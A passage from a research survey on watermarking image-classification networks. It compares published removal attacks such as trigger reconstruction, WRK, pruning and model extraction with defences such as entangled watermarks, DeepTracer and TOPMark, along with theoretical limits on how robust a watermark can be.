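All the marks with high noise tolerance failed. Low tolerance is evidently not enough to protect a mark, because Dehydra also removed the picture-specific patterns, whose tolerance was almost the same as SEW's. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a mark is safe when it tolerates less noise than ordinary pictures, for which they measured about 0.065, but the picture-specific patterns also meet that condition. They acknowledge that other features of a scheme affect its resistance too.

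Two of these results contradict the original tests of Dehydra. Exponential weighting kept 89% of its triggers here, but only about 7% when Lu and colleagues ran the attack. The pixel signature kept 93% here and about 9% in the original tests. The studies used different networks, VGG16 and ResNet-18, which may explain part of the gap. Qiu and colleagues say exponential weighting survived because of how it alters the network's weights.

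A failure of the detection step could also explain both results. Both marks have assorted labels, and Lu and colleagues showed that such marks survive almost intact when Dehydra misclassifies them as fixed-class marks. In the rerun, the attack lowered clean accuracy by less than one point on both networks, compared with about five points in the original study. This smaller drop would fit an attack that unlearned images from only one class.

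SEW's result may also depend partly on how Dehydra picks the class to unlearn. SEW's triggers all have one label, but a network that responds only to precise patches may not be unusually steady for that class, so Dehydra could pick the wrong class and unlearn images unrelated to the mark. The rerun used Dehydra's default settings, but a thief who knew about SEW could unlearn images for every class in turn, or search specifically for small, precise patches. Testing these attacks would show whether SEW prevents reconstruction or only defeats one version of Dehydra.

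### Removal without reconstruction

A thief can also weaken a mark without rebuilding anything. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, argue that most triggers are ordinary pictures with something added, so a decision boundary must lie between each picture and its marked version. Their attack, WRK, disturbs these boundaries in general:

1. Take some ordinary pictures and change each one strongly in the direction that most confuses the network.
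2. Give the changed pictures random labels.
3. Reset the network's last layer and fine-tune on the changed and unchanged pictures together, with a penalty that keeps the last layer from returning to its old weights.

With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data, WRK cut the watermark accuracy of four marks, including the entangled watermark and MEA-Defender, to below 10%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.15 points. Eight older removal methods each failed on at least one mark. One of them, a reconstruction method, reduced the entangled watermark to 13% but left a blended pattern at 78%.

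The SEW tests cover six attacks, but not WRK. A more specific mark could be harder for WRK to remove, because WRK's coarse changes may miss the mark's small region. It could also be easier to remove, because the boundary lies so close to the trigger that a slight shift would put the trigger on the other side.

Xiao and colleagues avoid these boundaries by using unaltered pictures from several unrelated classes as triggers and training the network to treat them as one group. An attacker has no added pattern to rebuild, and the owner checks whether the suspect network still groups the pictures together. After WRK, 95% to 97% of the triggers in five marked networks received either the chosen label or a second label to which the attack had shifted the group. Unmarked networks scored 7% to 15% on this measure. Counting both labels makes the mark look stronger than ordinary watermark accuracy would.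 In one test, the triggers still formed a clear group after WRK, but only 20% received the chosen label.

### Tolerance against specificity

Watermark augmentation and SEW both train the network on altered triggers, but augmentation gives them the chosen label and SEW gives them their true label. Every copy that augmentation adds is therefore an approximate trigger. These copies help the mark survive a thief who distorts queries, but they also give a thief who rebuilds triggers more inputs to find. SEW leaves fewer such inputs, but makes the trigger easier to disable with noise.

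Qiu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to every query. With a standard deviation of 0.05, SEW's watermark accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, below Guo and colleagues' usual threshold of 20%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.97% to 62.56%, so a thief who only added noise would have a poor service. But they left out the fine-tuning step that PST uses to restore accuracy on distorted pictures, so a thief may be able to keep more than 62.56%.

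An ordinary patch does not have this weakness. In Li and colleagues' backdoor experiments, moving a square did far more damage than adding noise. SEW therefore lacks the resistance to noise that patches normally have, and nothing in its training protects against movement.

Qiu and colleagues did not test SEW against shifts, rotations or warping. PST relies mainly on these, and its filtering also changes the patch's pixel values. A network trained to reject noisy patches may reject filtered ones too, so the SEW mark could be more vulnerable to PST than an ordinary patch, but only an experiment would show whether it is.

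Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that approximate triggers are an unavoidable result of tolerance. They start by assuming that a trigger x keeps its label y under most small changes δ:

Pr[ f(x + δ) = y ] ≥ 1 − η, for changes no larger than some ε.

Any trigger meant to survive compression or resizing has to satisfy a condition like this. A trigger also shifts the network's internal features in a particular direction. Because the network maps many different pictures to similar features, other changes to a picture can produce the same shift. Abad and colleagues estimate the direction by subtracting the average features of clean pictures from those of triggered ones, then adjust the pixels of new pictures to move their features that way.

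Such alternative triggers often still worked when the original did not. After the BAN repair method was applied, the original triggers worked 8% to 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, while newly optimised alternatives worked 74% to 87%. This complicates reconstruction attacks, because making a network forget one trigger may not remove the response behind it. When the researchers used alternative triggers for unlearning, trigger success stayed above 95% on CIFAR-10 for three of four backdoors. Dehydra may do better because it rebuilds whole batches from the network's stored averages instead of making small changes to particular pictures.

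However, the surviving alternative triggers are of little use to an owner. Verification uses the original triggers. A judge should not accept new ones that the owner finds by adjusting image pixels using the suspect network, since Fan and colleagues forged triggers in much the same way. Some of the alternatives may also be ordinary adversarial examples unrelated to the backdoor. Abad and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, and a standard attack that ignored the backdoor direction reached the same label more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10.

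### Could one mark have both?

Tolerance and specificity conflict directly only when they concern the same kind of change. For example, an owner could train the network to accept a patch that has moved but reject one that is noisy. *ComMark* offers some evidence that networks can make such distinctions. Its triggers are pictures compressed with the owner's own version of JPEG, and more than 99% of them produced the chosen label. Pictures altered in other ways produced it at most 19% of the time.

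A rough calculation suggests that moved patches and noisy patches can be far apart. If each colour value in a random patch is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, moving the patch by one pixel changes the values by a root mean square of about 0.41. If SEW's noise is measured on the same scale, this is about 11 times the 0.036 that its trigger tolerates. The owner could therefore give the chosen label to moved copies and the true label to noisy versions of each copy, without giving contradictory labels to nearly identical pictures.

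Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction give 25 positions, so the network would have to learn 25 narrow regions instead of one. Their combined volume would still be tiny compared with the region around an ordinary patch. Rotation and warping are harder to cover because they vary continuously and blend neighbouring pixels, which can resemble the changes that SEW trains the network to reject. Extra copies would also increase the variety and repetition that Dehydra uses to find a marked class.

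A thief can rebuild the triggers, make the network unlearn them, and then distort every query. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested this combination, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. A useful test would run Dehydra and then PST on the same marked network.

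## Are there limits that redundancy cannot pass?

Fine-tuning, pruning and trigger reconstruction all start from the stolen weights, so extra marks give an attacker more to erase. Model extraction trains a new network from scratch on the stolen network's outputs for ordinary images, so a mark can reach the copy only through those outputs.

Suppose a marked network and an unmarked one give the same answer to every ordinary picture. A thief who queries them with ordinary pictures collects the same training data from either, so a copy of the marked network is no more likely to label the white square "truck" than a copy of the unmarked one. Adding more triggers, adding more altered copies, or spreading the mark over more weights doesn't change this. A watermark can therefore survive extraction only if it changes the network's answers to some ordinary pictures.

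### Why the copy ignores the triggers

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate this with a tiny network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ normally lie between 0 and 1, and it should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also wants it to answer 1 whenever x₂ = −1, which never happens in ordinary use. With R(z) = max(0, z), the network answers 1 when this score is positive:

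x₁ + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1.

For ordinary inputs the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, as it should be. For x₂ = −1 it is x₁, so the trigger works. A copy trained on ordinary answers learned the score

0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1,

which is nearly the same for ordinary inputs. For x₂ = −1, however, it never rises above −0.04, so the copy answers 0. The mark disappeared even though the neuron that stored it, R(x₂ + 2), also took part in every ordinary answer.

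Larger networks behave similarly. *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (2019) found that training a new network on a marked network's answers removed all the existing marks tested.

### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues address this by making the network represent triggers and ordinary pictures alike. If a picture of a cat with a white square produces nearly the same internal features as a picture of a real truck, a copy of the network that learns to recognise trucks may also learn to label the marked cat "truck".

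To measure the overlap, they put triggers in one group and ordinary pictures of the chosen class in another. With hᵢ for the features of picture i and N for the number of pictures, the overlap is

S = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ e^(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/T) over j in i's group / Σ e^(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖²/T) over all k ],

where both inner sums leave out i itself, and T sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. If the groups form separate clusters, almost all of a picture's close neighbours belong to its own group, the fraction is near 1, and S is near 0. Mixing the groups raises S. The owner therefore minimises the usual penalty on wrong answers minus κS, summed over several layers, where κ sets the strength of the entanglement.

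Jia and colleagues then extracted each network by training a new one on its answers to its own training data. The table gives the watermark accuracy of the copies, after subtracting the rate for an unmarked network:

| Task | Ordinary mark | Entangled mark |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 66% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9% | 58% |
| Spoken commands | 4% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 6% | 25% |
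| CIFAR-10 | 8% | 19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8% | 22% |

Once the share of triggers that still work exceeds chance, adding triggers helps again. Jia and colleagues calculate that just under 100 queries would support an ownership claim at 95% confidence, even on CIFAR-10. But watermark accuracy there had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, so some copies probably kept almost none of the watermark.

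The entangled networks lost 0.81 points of clean accuracy on average compared with ordinary marked ones. A later paper, *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger losses relative to unmarked networks: 3.1 points on CIFAR-10, 6.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.2 on Caltech-101, a collection of larger photographs.

Xiao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for entanglement. For a simple linear model, they prove that extraction fails to reproduce the triggers' answers if these are at right angles to the answers the thief collects. For a basic type of network, they also prove that more overlap between triggers and ordinary pictures raises a quantity that earlier work linked to resistance against pruning and fine-tuning. The second result does not guarantee that the mark survives every attack, and their own WRK attack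 removed it.

### Eleven schemes, no survivor

Lukas and colleagues included the entangled mark among the eleven schemes they tested. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it survived when the thief trained a copy of the same design from scratch, but failed when the thief started from a network already trained on other pictures (transfer learning). Lukas and colleagues suggest that the mark sits in the simple features of the early layers, such as edges and textures. A pretrained network already has its own versions of these features, so it has little need to learn the owner's.

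Transfer learning removed all eleven marks on CIFAR-10 but only nine on ImageNet. Combining it with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, removed all eleven on both datasets. An attacker could therefore use this one procedure without knowing which scheme the owner had chosen.

The owner and the attacker could also each choose the best settings for their method, so a scheme did not fail merely because the owner had configured it badly. The result covers only the schemes and settings tested, and Lukas and colleagues say it does not show that watermarking is impossible.

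### A stronger reply to extraction

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *DeepTracer*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, build triggers from ordinary pictures instead of adding a foreign pattern:

1. Group the classes by their average features and choose four that are representative of the whole task.
2. Shrink one picture from each class and place the four in a grid.
3. Give every grid the label that an unmarked network considers least likely.
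4. Train the network on the grids and ordinary pictures together, with an extra penalty that pulls the output features of each class into a tight cluster.
5. Make a trial copy by extraction. Keep only triggers that work on both the marked network and the copy but fail on an unmarked network, then choose the 2,000 that the copy answers most confidently.

One use of redundancy is effective against extraction. The owner makes more triggers than needed and keeps those most likely to survive. In one test, this selection raised watermark accuracy on a stolen copy from 94.6% to 98.75%.

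The thieves in the main tests used public pictures, computer-generated pictures, or altered versions of a few seed pictures. They saw either all the class probabilities or only the top label.

| Thief's pictures and answers | CIFAR-10: watermark accuracy | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: watermark accuracy | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 100% | 86% | 100% | 51% |
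| Seed, probabilities | 82% | 66% | 37% | 26% |
| Seed, labels | 77% | 58% | 32% | 14% |
| Public, probabilities | 99% | 76% | 100% | 31% |
| Public, labels | 75% | 67% | 100% | 34% |
| Generated, probabilities | 100% | 26% | 35% | 4% |
| Generated, labels | 97% | 17% | 76% | 5% |

Every copy stayed above the 20% decision threshold, and embedding the mark reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. But most of the copies had lost too much accuracy to be worth stealing. Only one of the 18 copies in the comparison, which also covered Fashion-MNIST, kept clean accuracy within five points of the original, and that copy recognised every trigger.

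Some of the high scores may also be misleading. A copy with 17% clean accuracy on ten classes has learned very little, and may give the chosen label to a large share of pictures. Yang and colleagues' thefts with public pictures provide better evidence, but a thief with many pictures of the right kind could make a better copy, which would be a harder test of whether the mark survives.

### How much can a label reveal?

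Hu and colleagues argue that single-label answers force owners to choose between accuracy and a robust mark. Their argument uses mutual information, I(A; B), the amount that knowing A reveals about B. Let Ŷ be the label the network returns for a trigger, Y the trigger's true class, V the owner's chosen label, and C the number of classes. A label with C possible values can carry at most log C of information, so

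I(Ŷ; Y) + I(Ŷ; V | Y) ≤ log C.

The second term is what the answer reveals about the chosen label to somebody who already knows the true class. Rearranging gives the limit:

I(Ŷ; V | Y) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y).

With ten equally common classes, each answer can carry at most log₂ C = 3.32 bits. A network that always returns the true class uses all 3.32 bits to identify the class, which leaves none for the mark. If the network is right 95% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other classes, at most 0.45 bits per answer remain for the mark.

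The argument assumes that the chosen label is independent of the true class. Frontier stitching avoids the conflict because it labels its chosen inputs with their true classes. The evidence of ownership is that the marked network classifies these inputs correctly, while other networks misclassify them.

The limit also applies to the network's answers to triggers, not to its average accuracy. Adi and colleagues' network gave arbitrary labels to 100 abstract pictures and remained accurate on ordinary ones. Accuracy falls when the network also mislabels ordinary pictures that resemble the triggers, or when the owner needs ordinary answers to carry the mark into a copy.

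Even then, at 0.45 bits per answer, 20,000 ordinary answers could carry up to about 8,900 bits, far more than the 20 bits needed to reduce the chance of a false match to one in a million. Using that capacity would require control over which mistakes the network makes. The bound therefore rules out an independent mark in answers that are always correct, but not an accurate network whose labels carry a mark into a copy.

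Hu and colleagues tested the conflict with 250 rotated CIFAR-10 pictures from one class. Giving them all the same wrong label cut clean accuracy from 93.8% to 82.5%, a slightly larger drop than if the network had got that whole class wrong. Random labels lowered clean accuracy by only 2.3 points, but watermark accuracy fell from 92% to 16% after fine-tuning and to 13% after extraction.

### Hiding the mark below the top label

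Their method, TOPMark, stores the mark in the probabilities of the classes that the network does not choose. The owner gives each trigger a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then reads it as follows:

1. Ask the suspect network for its most likely classes and their probabilities.
2. Set aside the main prediction.
3. Split the remaining classes into two groups, using a hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and a secret key.
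4. Average the probabilities in each group. The group with the higher average gives the bit.

A rotated cat can keep the label "cat" while the owner trains the network to give one group of the other labels slightly more of the remaining probability. An unmarked network should match about half of the bits. The reading rule is fixed, so it has no parameters that a false claimant could fit to somebody else's network.

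Averaging adds redundancy within each answer. If a thief adds independent noise with variance σ² to the score of each class, the difference between the group averages has variance

σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups. Two groups of five give 0.4σ², and two groups of fifty give 0.04σ². More classes therefore protect the mark better, in the same way that more carrier weights protect a message.

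Hu and colleagues tested TOPMark by comparing 20 marked networks with 20 unmarked ones after fine-tuning, extraction and two kinds of pruning. At a 5% false accusation rate, TOPMark identified an average of 99.5% of the stolen networks across three image datasets. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points across six datasets of images, text and tables. Using only three probabilities per answer gave most of the benefit.

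The 5% error rate is high for an accusation of theft. The detection rate is also somewhat uncertain because each sample had only 20 networks, and identifying all 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. Detection fell to 55% when a thief extracted a CIFAR-100 network using only its top labels, although that copy's clean accuracy was also poor, at 52.5% compared with 75.6%.

A bigger weakness is that the thief controls what the stolen service returns. A service that returns only the top label hides the mark completely. A thief could also return probabilities but replace all those below the top one with their average, which would keep the top label the same and make the two groups always tie. The tests with random noise do not cover this. TOPMark avoids the single-label limit only as long as the thief publishes informative probabilities.

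### When does pruning pay?

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, look for a limit on what the thief can gain. In their game, the owner embeds a mark, and the thief, who does not know the triggers, decides what share k of the neurons to prune. The thief's gain minus cost is

bW(1 − e^(−ak)) − (c₁ + c₂)k,

where

- W is the watermark accuracy before the attack;
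- b is the value the thief places on removing the mark, relative to clean accuracy;
- a is the rate at which pruning weakens the mark;
- c₁ is the clean accuracy lost per unit of pruning;
- c₂ is the cost of the work per unit of pruning.

Each further cut removes less of the mark but costs the same. The thief should stop when the next cut would cost as much as it gains, bWa·e^(−ak) = c₁ + c₂. Solving for k gives

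k* = (1/a) · ln( bWa / (c₁ + c₂) ).

If bWa is no larger than c₁ + c₂, the first cut already costs more than it gains, so k* is zero.

Redundancy enters the formula through a, which Huang and colleagues set equal to γη/ρ, where ρ is the share of neurons that carry the mark, γ is the share of triggers in the training data, and η is the thief's skill at finding the right neurons. If nothing else changes, spreading the mark over twice as many neurons halves a, so the thief has to prune twice as much for the same effect. The formula also implies that more triggers make the mark decay faster, but the paper assumes this relation instead of deriving it.

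The model was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with a square patch on 1% of the training pictures. Pruning 5% of the neurons lowered watermark accuracy only from 90.39% to 85.04%, and clean accuracy from 79.47% to 78.85%. The fitted value of a was about 1.25. With that value, reaching a decision threshold of 20% would require pruning 121% of the neurons, so either this kind of pruning can never defeat the mark or the exponential formula fails when more neurons are pruned.

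The close match between the predicted optimum, k* = 2.07%, and the observed 2% is weak support for the model. With a at 1.25, this k* means that bWa exceeds c₁ + c₂ by less than 3%. Raising b by 10% would move the optimum to almost 10%. A table in the same paper gives a predicted optimum of 50% and an observed optimum of 3% for a layer with almost the same a.

In the model, the thief also gains from every point of watermark accuracy removed, but a real thief gains nothing until accuracy falls below the threshold. At the predicted optimum, about 88% of the triggers would still work and the owner would win the case.

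Huang and colleagues conclude that sparser marks are more robust, but this contradicts their assumption that a mark concentrated in fewer neurons has a smaller ρ, a larger a, and less resistance to pruning. They tested only one patch watermark and did not vary ρ, so their experiment cannot show which is correct. The game describes when pruning is worthwhile under its assumptions, but it does not establish a limit on how much protection redundancy can give.

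### What a general theorem guarantees

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, ask which learning tasks allow a secure watermark at all. They measure computation by the size of the circuit needed to carry it out. In their definition, the owner publishes an accurate model and later sends secret queries, which must meet three conditions:

- Somebody who trains their own model with as much computation as the owner can answer most of the queries correctly.
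- A thief with less computation cannot, even with the owner's model in hand.
- That thief also cannot tell the queries from ordinary inputs.

The first condition, which protects innocent developers, also limits what redundancy can do. A thief with enough computation and data can train a new model and answer as an innocent developer would. No watermark can prevent this without accusing innocent developers too, however many marks the owner adds.

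Their main theorem concerns any two-class task that a circuit of size S can learn. At least one of three things must exist:

- a watermark that is secure against thieves with somewhat less than √S computation;
- a defence of size about S that resists deceptive inputs from attackers with somewhat less than √S;
- a transferable attack, meaning ordinary-looking queries that fool every model of size S, including independently trained ones.

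The proof treats marking and removal as a game over all possible circuits of limited size. If the thief's best strategy wins often enough, it can be turned into a defence against deceptive inputs. Otherwise, the owner has queries that defeat the thief. These queries are a watermark if independent developers can answer them, and a transferable attack if they cannot.

The guarantee for owners is weak. If training takes 10¹⁸ operations, √S is only 10⁹ operations, which an ordinary computer can perform in about a second. Lukas and colleagues' attacks used far more computation than that. The theorem also requires triggers that look like ordinary inputs, so it does not cover white squares or abstract pictures.

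The three possibilities do not exclude one another. Głuch and colleagues construct simple tasks that allow both a watermark against fast thieves and a defence by parties with more computation. The theorem does not determine which possibility applies to photographs or rule out a watermark that resists thieves with more than √S computation. The firm limit comes from the definition, which requires the thief to have less computation than independent training takes.

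### The price of starting again

Lukas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet in about 100 hours on one graphics processor, which cost $43 at cloud prices. Extracting the model by transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. They conclude that computing costs would hardly deter anyone from stealing a model of this size.

The thief saves more on labels, because extraction needs many suitable pictures but the stolen network labels them. A thief who already had the labels would gain little from stealing a $43 model. Adi and colleagues had argued that removing their mark would be as hard as training a new model, even for an attacker with unlimited computing but restricted access to true labels. Shafieinejad and colleagues dispute this by making the same point about labels. They removed the mark with about as much computing as ordinary training and no true labels.

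Redundancy is also limited because a thief can choose the cheapest attack that works, and extraction costs the same whether the network has one trigger or ten thousand. Suppose fine-tuning costs $2 and extraction costs $10. If extra marks raise the cost of fine-tuning to $50, the thief can switch to extraction and pay only $10, unless the marks also survive extraction. Extra marks are more useful against a thief who has the weights but cannot collect enough pictures to train a copy.
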